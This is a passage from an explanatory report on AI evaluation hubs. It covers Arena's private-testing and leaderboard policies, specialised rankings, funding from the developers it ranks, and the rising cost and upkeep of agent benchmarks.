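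| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers still receive private scores and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No such rule |
| Choose models for contests according to how uncertain their scores are | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
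| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully adopted only the last of these. It has also partly addressed the problem of lucky scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

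Unequal access remains possible. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of contests are between public models only, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. It also shares conversations with the developers of the unreleased models. The April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. The later version drops that example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

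### What a hub can do for narrow tests

A hub can also produce specialised rankings. In November 2025, Arena sorted its prompts by occupation and added eight leaderboards, including one for law and government and one for medicine and healthcare. These cover the same models and use the same voting system as the general ranking, so they are easier to compare with it than most separate tests are. But prompts about medicine don't necessarily come from doctors, and hospitals can't send confidential records to a public site.

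A central operator can also correct a faulty measure for every model at once. In October 2026, Arena changed how it scores agents' use of the command line. The old score measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, so an agent that never failed got no credit. The new score counts failures per command. Many models changed position, so a buyer who had relied on the old ranking would have had to check the new one.

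Arena is also adding other kinds of evidence. Its *Product Changelog* records two rankings introduced in July 2026, one based on factual accuracy and the other produced by software trained to predict users' votes. Professional users care more about accuracy than popularity. Predicted votes are easier to obtain than real ones, but may repeat the voters' mistakes.

### Who pays for the tests

Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Its customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Arena's annualised revenue had more than tripled from $30 million in December 2025. This income can support a free public service, but much of it comes from companies whose models Arena ranks.

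The same business model failed for a competitor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) that Yupp closed in March 2026 despite attracting more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI laboratories. Its closure shows that a large number of volunteers isn't enough to keep such a site open, though one failure doesn't prove that there is room for only one.

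Independent evaluators face rising costs, especially for tests of agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures from several projects.

| Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| HELM in 2022, one commercial model | $85 to $10,926 |
| GAIA, a test of general assistants, one agent | $8 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 research papers | $9,500 |
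| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models on nine benchmarks | $40,000 |

These are mostly the costs of a single run. An agent can succeed once and fail the next time, and running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can cut the computing needed for some fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing the ranking much. For agents, the best methods cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each task involves many steps.

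A more expensive agent doesn't always get better results. On a web browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. Prices have changed with newer models, but a company comparing agents still needs to know the cost as well as the score.

High costs favour hubs, because one organisation can run a test once for everybody. An AI company, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test. The article argues that independent groups can save a similar amount of money by sharing complete results. It promotes Every Eval Ever as the solution, and people behind that project helped write the article, but the argument is sound if the records are detailed enough to reuse.

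Duplicate runs can also be useful. If eight hospitals run the same agent on the same public tasks with the same settings, together they produce eight repetitions, which a single laboratory might not be able to afford. But if they report only average scores, nobody can tell whether the agent fails the same tasks each time.

Someone also has to maintain the tests. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe their experience with inspect_evals, a collection of tests for the Inspect harness that anyone can contribute to. New evaluations appear quickly and in many places, so finding them and deciding which to include is hard. Incomplete documentation makes the original results hard to reproduce. Judging a test's quality takes a lot of work and often requires knowledge of the field.

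Most of the collection's nine categories are broad, such as reasoning, knowledge and agents, and law and medicine are not among them. A profession that wanted its own section would have to supply people to write, review and repair the tests.
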